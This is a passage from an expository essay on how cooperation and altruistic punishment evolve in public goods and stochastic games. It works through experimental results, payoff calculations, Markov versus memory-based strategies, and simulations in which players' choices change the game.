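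Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, rely on competition between groups instead. They argue that punishers lose little when defectors are rare, so selection within a group is weak against punishers once they are common, and even modest competition between groups can preserve them. With the numbers used by Dong and colleagues, a punisher earns only 0.035 less than a contributor if there is one defector, and the same if there are none, whereas a contributor earns 1 less than a defector in the same group, however rare defectors are. Pilot sessions for *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025) illustrate how little punishers may lose in a cooperative group. Groups of five rarely punished, because most had no defector, whereas groups of ten nearly always had at least one.

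This solution requires groups to remain different from one another, and more cooperative groups to replace or influence the rest. Fowler objects that it also does little to explain how punishment begins. A lone punisher among nine defectors would give up 0.315 to fine each of them 0.2, and that fine is much less than the 0.7 each gains by defecting. Adding optional participation has mixed effects. In the simulations of *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022), the option to stay out made cooperation harder to evolve in small groups, and helped in large groups only within a limited range of payoffs for staying out.

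Punishers could also coordinate. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010), observe that people often punish free riders as a group when doing so is cost-effective. In the ten-agent game, three punishers take only 0.6 from a defector, while four take 0.8, which makes contributing the better choice. Punishers who wait until there are enough of them avoid paying for fines that don't deter anyone. But they need a reliable way to find out who else is willing to punish. Unless punishing brings them enough extra cooperation, they also still earn less than contributors who never punish.

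Players who interact mainly with neighbours can form clusters in which punishers benefit from each other's cooperation. Wen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations*, simulated players on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Players earned 1 from mutual cooperation and 1.2 from exploiting a cooperator, and they copied successful neighbours. With a fine of 0.2, punishing one's own neighbours sustained some cooperation until each punishment cost more than 0.15. Punishing neighbours' neighbours instead produced more cooperation when the cost was below 0.04, but none when it was above 0.1. At a cost of 0.03, raising the fine for neighbours' neighbours above 0.1 allowed second-order free riders to replace the punishers, and cooperation returned only when the fine exceeded 0.58.

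Punishing may also make the public good itself more productive. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) adds punishers to a game in which the multiplier depends on how many players follow each strategy. If extra punishers raise the multiplier enough, a player who starts punishing can recover her costs through her own share of the pool. This assumes that punishment directly affects productivity, which may not be true of many public goods.

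The most familiar solution is to have an institution do the punishing. A fleet might hire an inspector, for example, so that no single captain has to confront an overfisher. But someone must pay the inspector, and a captain who doesn't contribute still benefits from the inspections. As Sigmund points out, a system of sanctions is itself a public good, so this solution assumes that the institution can also compel people to pay for it.

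Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) later modelled such institutions as funds that players pay into before the game begins. Players pay even when nobody defects, which makes the fund less efficient than punishment by individuals, but non-payers are easy to identify even when everyone contributes to the public good. When the fund also fined these second-order free riders, it outcompeted individual punishers; otherwise, individual punishers did better. The institution depended on these fines and on optional participation, but not on altruistic preferences, since the players copied successful strategies and had no concern for one another.

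### How people punish

The participants in Fehr and Gächter's experiments were students in Zurich. Sigmund reports that contributions averaged slightly over 50% of the endowment without punishment and close to 60% with it. The difference grew when the game was repeated, as contributions fell from round to round without punishment but rose quickly towards the full endowment with it. This happened even when players knew they would never meet the same person twice, and so could not benefit from any change in a free rider's behaviour.

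*Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2009) estimates from these experiments that players spent, on average, about 0.2 units punishing someone for each token by which that person contributed less than they did. At that rate, punishment from one player is about enough to cancel the gain from free riding. A player who contributes 10 tokens fewer than each of the other three saves 6 units but loses about 6 units to punishment from each of them.

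People's willingness to punish strangers doesn't mean they care about the strangers' payoffs. In Hetzer and Sornette's simulations, agents who began by neither contributing nor punishing evolved the observed level of punishment if they disliked earning less than others who had contributed the same or less. They didn't need to dislike earning more. The simulations don't explain where this dislike of earning less comes from, because Hetzer and Sornette gave it to the agents at the start.

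*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) reports an experiment that compared people inclined to free ride with people inclined to return cooperation. When others contributed less than they did, the two groups punished them about equally. Those inclined to free ride also contributed more when others could punish them. People who free ride on contributions are therefore not necessarily second-order free riders, who leave punishment to others.

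People do not seem to punish only to influence others. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reports that players in experiments by Fudenberg and Pathak still punished when others could not immediately see it. Punishing may not improve a person's reputation either. Li and Mifune (2023), in *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively*, found that people judged punishers unfavourably, whether the free riders acted out of greed or fear of being exploited.

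Punishment is also sometimes aimed at contributors. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior* cites a study of 16 groups of participants in which this was widespread. It also cites evidence that cooperators become less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation breaks down, if free riders can retaliate. In an experiment that Sigmund describes, players could refuse to help free riders in a separate game. Unlike fining them, this saved the players money. Players then fined people less often, but aimed their fines more accurately at free riders and got more cooperation from them.

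### Does punishment pay?

Even when punishment raises contributions, the fines and the cost of imposing them may use up the gains. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, average earnings were usually lower in the rounds with punishment. In the repeated two-player games of *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008), the option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned the most tended not to punish.

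*When Punishment Pays* objects that this design differs from most research on punishment. Players chose between cooperating, defecting and punishing in each round, so they couldn't cooperate and punish at the same time. With only two players, they could also retaliate by defecting, as in Tit-for-Tat. In a larger group, defecting harms cooperators and free riders alike, whereas a fine can target the free rider. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, also found no benefit in a two-player game, even though some players could punish more severely than others. A defector was most likely to start cooperating if her partner cooperated, and adding punishment didn't help. In some circumstances it made her more likely to defect again and retaliate. These results are good evidence that punishment has no benefit between pairs, but they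 don't settle whether it has one in groups.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, addressed that question with 7,100 online participants and 360 versions of the game. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for 1 to 30 rounds. The researchers paired each game with one that differed only in whether players could punish. They scored earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes fully, before any punishments or rewards.

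| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first set of games | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second set | 74% | 82% |
| Earnings score, first set | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Earnings score, second set | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Most harmful version in second set, earnings score | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Most helpful version in second set, earnings score | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Punishment raised contributions but lowered earnings on average, although the fall in earnings in the second set was not quite statistically significant. The range of effects matters more than the average, because the ability to punish made some groups much better off and others much worse off. Differences between the games accounted for about a third of the variation in the estimated effects, and the rest was due to chance. The participants came from similar online pools, so the experiment can't show how the effects vary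 between societies.

A statistical model based on the first set of games explained 53% of the variation in earnings with punishment in the second set. Average forecasts by 53 academics explained only 2%, and those by 500 laypeople 5%. The most important feature in the statistical model was whether players could talk to each other. Punishment worked better when they could, and longer games made it more effective only in that case. The option to reward others also helped. The ratio of the fine to its cost, which is central to the theoretical models, hardly improved the predictions.

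Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking helps groups agree on what they expect of each other and coordinate their punishment, so that they neither punish some free riders too much nor leave others unpunished. This would fit the theory of coordinated punishment, but the experiment didn't test why communication helped.

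## What does an analysis without states leave out?

Threats, contracts and fines work by changing what a player can expect to gain or lose. If overfishing depletes the stock, it also reduces future catches, however other players react. An analysis without states leaves out this later loss, which can make altruism look more necessary than it is or hide a dilemma.

### The value of the next state

The value of a state is the total discounted payoff that a player can expect from that state onwards, given how everyone will play. An action is therefore worth

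payoff now + γ × expected value of the next state.

The second term is the continuation value. Suppose a captain expects to earn 10 in total from a plentiful stock and 4 from a depleted one, with γ = 0.9. Overfishing earns her 2 more this season but depletes the stock half the time. This lowers her continuation value by 0.9 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.7, so she earns more by holding back, even if no other captain finds out what she did.

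Concern for others applies to both terms. Suppose defecting gains a player g now and costs the other player l now. Suppose also that the worse state it leads to costs her G and the other player L in discounted future payoffs. She cooperates if

α ≥ (g − G)/(l + L).

In a single encounter, G and L are zero, so the formula reduces to g/l, which is c/b in the donation game. If defection harms a state that both players depend on, the numerator falls and the denominator rises, so a player needs less concern for the other in order to cooperate. If defection improves the next state, she needs more. The formula and the values of α below are new calculations.

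### When cooperation improves the next state

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simplest example with helpful feedback, a donation game with two states and selfish players. Cooperation costs c in both states, but it gives the other player b_A in the productive state A and only b_B in the degraded state B. The next round takes place in A if both players cooperate and in B if either defects. The players see only which state they are in, so a strategy consists of one choice for A and one for B.

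Suppose both players cooperate in both states. A player who defects once saves c, and the next round then takes place in B instead of A. Since both cooperate in that round, she receives b_B instead of b_A, and the game then returns to A. Her defection has cost her γ(b_A − b_B), so cooperating in both states pays if

γ > c/(b_A − b_B).

Now suppose both cooperate in A but defect in B. A single defection then traps them in B, where they earn nothing. Cooperating in A is worth (b_A − c)/(1 − γ), and defecting is worth b_A, so cooperating pays if

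γ > c/b_A.

In B, neither player gains by cooperating alone, because the other's defection keeps the game in B. This gives the GRIM condition with b_A in place of b, and Geng and colleagues note that the two games are formally equivalent. Here the degraded state replaces the players' memory.

The condition for cooperating in both states depends on the gap between the two benefits, not on how large either benefit is. If b_A and b_B were equal, the condition could never hold, which is why selfish players can't sustain unconditional cooperation in an ordinary repeated game. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019) also finds that the gap between the games is decisive when strategies evolve.

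Let b_A = 2, b_B = 1.2 and c = 1. Selfish players can sustain cooperation in A if γ exceeds 0.5. They would need γ above 1.25 to cooperate in B as well, and that is impossible. Two patient, selfish captains who respond only to the state of the stock can therefore protect a plentiful stock but will never restore a depleted one.

Altruism can make up the difference. Defecting in B saves c and costs the other player b_B now, and each player loses γ(b_A − b_B) in the next round. The weight that each must give to the other's payoff is therefore

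α = [c − γ(b_A − b_B)] / [b_B + γ(b_A − b_B)].

The corresponding weight in A is lower, because a donation there is worth more to the other player.

| γ | α to cooperate with a cooperator in A | α to cooperate with a cooperator in B | α to cooperate with a defector in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |

Analysing each state as a separate one-round game gives the first row, however patient the players are. At γ = 0.9, this overstates by more than fivefold the concern needed to keep both players cooperating.

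The last column doesn't change because cooperating with a defector leaves the game in B, so the cooperator can't expect a better state to follow. Mutual defection in B remains an equilibrium for any α below 0.83, however patient the players are. Patience therefore makes cooperation much easier to maintain but no easier for one player to start alone. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, each captain will help restore the stock if she expects the other to help, but not otherwise.

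The feedback can also make cooperation harder. For example, a gift may be worth less to somebody who is already well off, so mutual help in one round reduces the value of help in the next. Suppose the benefit is 1.8 after mutual cooperation and 2 after any other outcome, with c still equal to 1. The α needed to keep cooperating is then 0.56 at γ = 0, 0.65 at γ = 0.5 and 0.73 at γ = 0.9. Patient players need a higher α because they give more weight to the better state that follows a defection.

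In larger groups, the effect of the feedback depends on whether the damage can be repaired. Geng and colleagues also analyse a public goods game for n players, with a multiplier of M_A in the productive state and M_B in the degraded one. The chance that the productive state degrades equals the proportion of players who defect, and it recovers only if everyone cooperates. If players are patient enough to restore the degraded state, cooperation in both states is an equilibrium for selfish players when

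n < M_A + γ(M_A − M_B).

With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2, groups of three or four can meet this condition, but groups of five cannot, however patient they are. Each extra member reduces the chance that a single defection will cause damage, and the damage lasts only one round. If the players would instead defect forever once the state had degraded, the condition for cooperating in the productive state becomes

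n < M_A + γ(M_A − 1)/(1 − γ).

Even ten players can then cooperate if γ exceeds 0.8. The prospect of permanent collapse deters defection in large groups more effectively, but it also means one mistake can end cooperation for good.

### A dilemma that no single round shows

A single round of the donation game shows that there is a dilemma, but the dilemma in the next example, also a new calculation, doesn't appear in any single round. Two people harvest a shared forest. Each season, each takes either 0.5 (a gentle harvest) or 1 (a hard harvest), and neither person's choice affects what the other earns that season. However, each hard harvest adds 0.08 to the chance that the forest dies before the next season, after which both earn nothing. Let γ = 0.9.

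In any one season, harvesting hard earns a person 0.5 more and doesn't reduce what the other person earns. If we analyzed that season alone, we would see no conflict, and even a perfect altruist would harvest hard. To see the conflict, we need to compare ways of harvesting over many seasons.

Two people who always harvest gently earn 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 each. If one harvests hard and the other gently, the forest survives each season with probability 0.92, so the hard harvester earns 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.92) = 5.81. The gentle partner earns half as much, 2.91. If both harvest hard, the survival probability is 0.84 and each earns 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.84) = 4.10.

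| First harvester | Second always gentle | Second always hard |
|---|---|---|
| Always gentle | R = 5.00 | S = 2.91 |
| Always hard | T = 5.81 | P = 4.10 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma because of the continuation value. A person who harvests hard once beside a gentle partner gains 0.5 now. She also adds a risk of 0.08 to a forest that is worth 5 to each person next season, which lowers each person's expected payoff by 0.9 × 0.08 × 5 = 0.36. Her net gain is 0.14, but the two together lose 0.22. She will harvest gently only if α is at least 0.14/0.36 = 0.39, which is also the table's greed threshold, (T − R)/(R − S).

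If the other person harvests hard, she needs an α of 0.69 to harvest gently, because the forest is then worth only 4.10 to each of them and a gentle harvest protects less. If both people have an α between 0.39 and 0.69, it is an equilibrium for both to harvest gently and also for both to harvest hard, as in a stag hunt.

Patience has an unusual effect in this game:

| γ | Both gentle (R) | Hard beside gentle (T) | Both hard (P) | Resulting game |
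|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.50 | 3.79 | 3.05 | no dilemma: both do better by harvesting hard |
| 0.90 | 5.00 | 5.81 | 4.10 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.95 | 10.00 | 7.94 | 4.95 | stag hunt |

Below a γ of about 0.86, both people care so little about the future that they would rather use up the forest together. Between 0.86 and 0.93, both would prefer an agreement to use the forest gently, but each would break the agreement. Above 0.93, each has a selfish reason to keep it. Raising γ therefore creates the dilemma before it removes the temptation to defect. In the repeated donation game, by contrast, both players prefer mutual cooperation at every γ.

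Similarly, a more fragile forest can need less altruism to protect it. At γ = 0.9, both people do better by harvesting hard if each hard harvest adds less than about 0.056 to the chance of collapse. If it adds more than about 0.111, a selfish person harvests gently when their partner does.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a related pattern in a model of two competing firms that each choose how fast to develop a technology, such as artificial intelligence. A more advanced technology brings a firm higher profits, but if the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. The firms' strategies depend only on how advanced each firm's technology and the safety research are. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When the risk is intermediate, both are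 equilibria, and when it is high, restraint is an equilibrium but racing is not.

In the forest, mutual hard harvesting remains an equilibrium however great the risk. Fudenberg and Koh's model differs because the risk depends only on the leading firm, which can reduce it alone by pausing. The firms don't care about anyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms considered the harm a disaster would do to society.

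### Payoff tables for whole policies

The table for the forest compares policies rather than single moves. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation a player may observe. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) also uses policies to define a sequential social dilemma. The definition requires a stochastic game and two non-overlapping sets of policies, one labelled cooperative and the other defecting. R, S, T and P are the expected long-run payoffs from a given starting state when players use policies from these sets. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, for at least one starting state, these payoffs form a social dilemma in the broad sense that includes stag hunts.

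A short formula gives the four payoffs for the forest, but Leibo and colleagues had to estimate theirs by simulation. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back, and each can fire a beam that removes the other for a while. They trained some agents where apples were plentiful and others where apples were scarce, which produced peaceful and aggressive policies. They paired these policies in every combination and averaged the rewards to fill in the payoff table. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas.

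Gathering also shows why the timing of payoffs matters. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* describes sequential dilemmas as situations in which selfish acts bring immediate benefits and the harm to the group develops later. This is true of the forest, where patience eventually favours restraint. In Gathering, however, an agent that fires its beam benefits only later, when it can collect apples without a rival. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor were more aggressive, so patience doesn't always favour cooperation.

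A table over policies depends on which policies the researcher labels as cooperative. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation in such games is usually a matter of degree. They measure something like the rate of beam use and choose two cut-offs. Policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperative, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

The choice of cut-offs can change how much altruism the game seems to require. Suppose the harvesters could also take 0.75, which adds 0.04 to the chance of collapse. If we label 0.75 as cooperation and 1 as defection, the payoffs are R = 4.36, S = 3.61, T = 4.81 and P = 4.10. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the greed threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.59, even though the forest and the people are the same as before. It rises because a partner who takes 0.75 makes the forest less likely to survive,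 which leaves less future income to protect.

A table with two policies can also miss a better third one. If it contains only Tit-for-Tat and Always Defect, two Tit-for-Tat players appear to have no reason to change. But Garrido-Merchán calculates that, with the standard payoffs and γ = 0.6, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 7.81 against Tit-for-Tat, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation. Willis and colleagues also restrict each agent to a choice between fixed policies when they estimate s*, the self-interest level of simulated worlds. Their estimate is only reliable if no policy outside the chosen sets can exploit the cooperative ones. The forest doesn't have this problem, because the best reply to a partner who harvests the same way every season is also to repeat one action every season.

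The payoff table also doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. In Leibo and colleagues' other game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching prey together than alone. Wolfpack and Gathering can both yield a prisoner's dilemma, but the skill that needs coordination is cooperation in Wolfpack and aiming at a rival in Gathering. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions of a stag hunt on a grid that yield the same kind of payoff table. Learning agents settled on very different behaviour in these versions, depending on details such as how the stag moved.

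Other definitions avoid labelling policies. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the price of anarchy, which compares the total payoff in the worst equilibrium with the highest total any combination of policies can achieve. A game is a dilemma if the worst equilibrium has a lower total. In the forest, mutual hard harvesting gives a total of 8.2 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9, and 9.9 out of a possible 20 when γ is 0.95. By this measure the dilemma is worse at 0.95, although selfish people could then sustain gentle harvesting.

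In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) use a stricter test, under which a game is a social dilemma only if no pair of policies that maximises the total payoff is an equilibrium. The forest is a dilemma by this test at γ = 0.9, but not at 0.95. The test shows whether committed cooperators can be exploited, while the price of anarchy measures how bad the outcome of self-interest can be. The test is therefore closer to the question of whether altruism is needed, because it separates the temptation to exploit a cooperator from mere distrust.

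### Seeing the state but not the past

The results for the forest and the two-state donation game assume that players use Markov strategies, which respond only to the current state. If each player's Markov strategy is a best reply to the others' from every state, the strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013) explains that theorists value this concept partly because it is simple to understand and compute. But the restriction excludes strategies that depend on past actions, such as Tit-for-Tat and GRIM, so it can make altruism seem necessary for cooperation when remembering those actions would be enough to sustain it.

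The restriction matters most in an ordinary repeated game. With only one state, a player who responds only to the state cannot react to a defection, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect in every round. Garrido-Merchán points out that one bit of memory is enough to sustain cooperation, because a player can then record whether the other defected. In the two-state donation game, the state supplies one bit. If the game is in B, at least one player defected in the last round, but the state doesn't show who.

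The forest's survival is even less informative about how people behaved, because the forest usually survives a hard harvest. At γ = 0.9, people who see only whether the forest is alive need an α of 0.39 to keep harvesting gently. If they also see each other's harvests, even selfish people can keep harvesting gently. Suppose they agree that after any hard harvest by one person, both will harvest hard for one season and then return to gentle harvesting. As before, the first hard harvest brings a net gain of 0.14. If the forest is still alive, the season of retaliation then lowers its value from 5 to 4.78. The person who harvested hard first therefore loses 0.9 × 0.92 × 0.22 = 0.18, which is more than she gained.

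The threat is also credible, because during the season of retaliation each person earns 4.78 in total by harvesting hard and would earn only 4.64 by harvesting gently. With the stronger threat of harvesting hard forever, selfish people can keep an agreement to harvest gently whenever γ is at least 0.88, whereas without memory γ would have to be at least 0.93. For γ between 0.86 and 0.88, the dilemma remains even with memory, because the worst available punishment is too weak.

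Memory and changing states can also reinforce each other. In an ordinary repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, WSLS fails between selfish players because a defector saves 1 now and loses only 1 a round later. Now suppose a defection also moves the game to state B, where the benefit is 1.2. When the players resume cooperation, their first round takes place in B, so each earns 0.2 instead of 1. The defector loses another 0.8, and cooperation pays if

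γ + 0.8γ² ≥ 1,

or γ ≥ 0.66. WSLS players also cooperate in B after a round of mutual defection, which restores state A. Selfish players who see only the state could never do this with the same payoffs. Neither the state nor the memory is enough to bring selfish players back from B to A here, but together they are.

Lerer and Peysakhovich conclude that learning agents without memory can't maintain cooperation. In their game Coins, two players move around a small board collecting coins of two colours, one for each player. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The players do best in total if each collects only their own colour, but each is tempted to take the other's coins too. The current picture of the board doesn't show who took which coins earlier, so an agent that sees only this picture can't reward past cooperation.

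An agent with memory still has to decide what counts as a defection, since no single step on the board is one. Lerer and Peysakhovich measure a defection by how much the partner gains from it. For each move the partner makes, their agent estimates how much more the partner can expect to earn in the long run than it would have from the cooperative move, assuming that both cooperate afterwards. The agent adds up these gains, and when the total passes a set limit, it switches to a selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperation. In the forest, the gain would be the 0.14 from a hard harvest, and one season of retaliation would be enough. A partner that takes an unexpected route to a coin of its own colour gains nothing by it, so the agent doesn't retaliate.

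Memory makes cooperation possible, but Lerer and Peysakhovich stress that constant mutual defection is still an equilibrium when agents can remember, so memory doesn't ensure that learning agents will cooperate. *History Matters* (2026) gives a two-period example in which one agent's second move can reward cooperation in the first period, which a strategy based only on the state cannot do. It concludes that history-dependent strategies may support equilibria with higher returns.

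How much players lose by ignoring the past also depends on what the state records. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the state includes how far each firm has advanced, which is the sum of all its past choices, so a firm that responds only to the state can still react when its rival pulls ahead. Remembering the full history doesn't always help. When the risk of disaster is low and a condition on discounting holds, two firms that remember everything and start level with safety research still race forever in every equilibrium in which they would carry out all their threats. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a larger lead before the other responds.

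## When does cooperation evolve if choices change the game?

In the two-state donation game, selfish players who remember the previous round can keep each other cooperating and recover from a lapse. In 2018, Hilbe and colleagues used simulations to test whether selfish players would come to cooperate this way by copying those who earn more.

### Why defectors lose twice

Their main example has the same payoffs as before, with a cost of c = 1 and a benefit of b₁ = 2 in the richer game (game 1) and b₂ = 1.2 in the poorer one (game 2). The next round takes place in game 1 only if both players cooperate.

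Each player has a memory-one strategy, a rule that chooses a move based on the current state and both players' moves in the previous round. Here those previous moves determine the state, so a strategy needs only one instruction for each of the four possible outcomes of that round. This gives 16 strategies, including Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat, GRIM and WSLS. Players accidentally make the wrong move once in a thousand rounds.

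Each population had 100 members, who played endless games without discounting. Populations soon approached full cooperation when the game changed with the players' choices, but mostly defected when players repeated only game 1 or only game 2.

Cooperation evolved because win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) became stable. A player who defects once gains 1, but then loses 1 through the other player's response and another 0.8 because cooperation resumes in the poorer game.

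For any two donation games, WSLS is an equilibrium among patient players if

(2q₂ − q₀)b₁ + (1 − 2q₂ + q₀)b₂ ≥ 2c.

Here q₂ is the probability that the next round takes place in game 1 after both players cooperate, and q₀ is the same probability after neither does. The probability after exactly one player cooperates, q₁, does not appear because WSLS players both defect in the round after a one-sided defection, and mutual defection earns nothing in either game.

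In the example, q₂ = 1 and q₀ = 0, so the left side is 2 × 2 − 1.2 = 2.8 and the right side is 2. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated all eight rules under which the number of cooperators fully determines the next game. Each row of the table covers two of these rules, one for each possible value of q₁.

| Game after mutual cooperation | Game after mutual defection | Left side of the condition (2 needed) | Substantial cooperation |
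|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2b₁ − b₂ = 2.8 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | b₁ = 2.0 | no |
| 2 | 2 | b₂ = 1.2 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 2b₂ − b₁ = 0.4 | no |

Players spent most of their time in the richer game under six of the eight rules, but they cooperated under only two of those six. Under the other four, mutual defection led to the richer game. When b₁ was close to 3, cooperation evolved under all four rules that lead from mutual cooperation to game 1.

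The second row shows that the main example is favourable. With b₁ = 2, game 1 alone lies exactly on the threshold for WSLS, so a slightly higher benefit would make WSLS stable without any feedback. With b₂ = 1.2, WSLS is stable in the changing game only if b₁ is at least 1.6. In the simulations, feedback made the most difference when b₁ was between about 1.5 and 2.5. Cooperation failed below that range even with feedback, and repetition alone was enough to sustain it above that range.

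Feedback also mattered less in shorter games. When γ was between 0.9 and 0.99, so that games lasted 10 to 100 rounds on average, all three versions produced substantial cooperation. GRIM was the most common strategy in these games because they usually ended before anybody made a mistake. The advantage of a changing game might also be smaller in large populations with frequent mutations, since these cooperated well even in Nowak's fixed games.

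### Fast damage and slow recovery

Hilbe and colleagues also varied how severely defection harms a public good. Four players each decide whether to contribute 1 unit, and the multiplier on contributions in the next round depends on how many players contributed. When all four contribute every round, each earns 0.6 per round.

| Harm from defection | Multiplier after 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 contributors | Cooperation | Average payoff |
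|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Gradual | 1.6, 1.45, 1.3, 1.15, 1 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Delayed | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| None | 1.6 in every case | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Here, "delayed" means that the public good deteriorates only when nobody contributes. The players with the most robust public good earned the least because they rarely contributed to it.

WSLS is an equilibrium in the first three versions, so its stability doesn't explain their order. Hilbe and colleagues point out that a permanent defector among WSLS players earns least when the harm is immediate. By their payoff formulas, however, this difference can come only from mistakes. Without mistakes, WSLS players resume contributing only after everyone has defected, when the multiplier is 1 in all three versions, so the defector earns about 0.375 per round in each.

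More forgiving groups probably matter more. A free rider among three players who always contribute earns 0.75 per round if the harm is immediate, 1.09 if it is gradual and 1.2 if it is delayed, so immediate harm limits what defectors gain when a population becomes too lenient.

The ranking stayed the same in a two-player game where players could reach the worst state only after several rounds of mutual defection. But the differences were smaller when the harm was mild. When the benefit could fall from 1.8 to no lower than 1.4, cooperation was 63% with immediate harm and 45% with none.

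Recovery, by contrast, should be neither too easy nor too hard. In another example, with b₁ = 1.9 and b₂ = 1.4, any defection leads to game 2, and mutual cooperation there leads back to game 1 with probability q. If q is 0, the first mistake traps the players in game 2, where the benefit is too low for WSLS. With q = 0, a WSLS population survived an average of 24 new strategies before one replaced it. With q = 1, it survived about 930.

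But quick recovery also helps a player who cooperates in game 2 only to return to game 1 and defect there. Against WSLS, this player earns

[b₂ − c + qb₁ + (1 − q)b₂]/3

per round, which is 0.77 at q = 1 and 0.62 at q = 0.1. Two WSLS players earn about 0.9 each. Slower recovery makes exploitation less profitable, although it also prolongs the damage after an honest mistake. Average payoffs were therefore highest at an intermediate q.

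The same trade-off appears when a defection can end a relationship. If each round with a defection ends it with probability q, players who always cooperate can resist Always Defect when

q ≥ (1 − γ)c / [γ(b − c)].

With b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, unconditional cooperators can resist defectors if each defection has a one in a thousand chance (q) of ending the relationship. They can never do so in an ordinary repeated game, but here a defector risks losing a long and profitable relationship even if the other player never retaliates. Average payoffs peaked at a small positive q, because at higher values too many relationships ended by accident.

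A temporary break can also be enough. Suppose any defection suspends the relationship, which resumes with probability q in each later round. A permanent defector then earns b once every 1 + 1/q rounds on average, so unconditional cooperators do at least as well if q ≤ (b − c)/c. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, the break must last at least two rounds on average.

### When the first defector wins for good

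In all these examples, defection damages something that the defector also needs. If defection instead brings a lasting advantage, a changing game can rule out cooperation that patient players could otherwise sustain. Hilbe and colleagues give an example that begins as an ordinary donation game. If only one player defects, then in every later round she receives b and the other player loses c, whatever either of them does. If both make the same choice, they continue with the original game.

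With b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 per round. The first player to defect alone earns 3 per round forever, while the other loses 1. The other player cannot punish her afterwards, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, however patient the players are. In a fishery, something similar could happen if the first boat to overfish earned enough to buy up the fishing rights.

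Concern for the other player would still help. Defecting first gains a player 1 per round and lowers the other's payoff by 3, so she prefers to keep cooperating if α is at least 1/3, which is c/b, the same weight as in a single encounter. In the ordinary repeated donation game, patience could replace concern one for one, but here it can't replace any of it. Hilbe and colleagues note that a version of the folk theorem holds for stochastic games in which players can always get from any state to any other. Here they can't, because the first lone defection is irreversible.

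### Feedback without foresight

Environmental feedback by itself isn't enough either. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, modelled a large population whose members always cooperate or always defect. As Hilbe and colleagues describe the model, the share of cooperators, x, changes at the rate

x(1 − x) × (cooperators' present payoff − defectors' present payoff).

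The shared environment improves when the fraction of cooperators, x, exceeds 1/(1 + θ) and deteriorates when x is lower. Here θ measures how strongly cooperators restore the environment. With θ = 2, at least a third of the population must cooperate to prevent decline.

When players' choices change the game, cooperation can rise and fall in endless cycles if players do better by cooperating in a poor environment and by defecting in a rich one. Cooperators spread while the environment is poor and eventually restore it. Defectors then spread and degrade it until cooperating is again the better choice.

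If every state is a prisoner's dilemma, however, cooperators can never recover. In a donation game, defectors earn c more than cooperators in every environment, so the share of cooperators, x, always changes at the rate −cx(1 − x). With c = 1, this share falls from 50% to below 1% within five units of time, whether the environment is rich or poor. Hilbe and colleagues prove that cooperation dies out whenever cooperators earn less than defectors in every state.

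The players in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations don't foresee anything either, but they copy strategies according to average payoffs over the whole repeated game, which include the later losses from a defection. They can also respond to what a particular partner did. In the model by Weitz and colleagues, payoffs reflect only the present round, and a defector's damage to the environment falls on everyone equally.

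### When each pair has its own game

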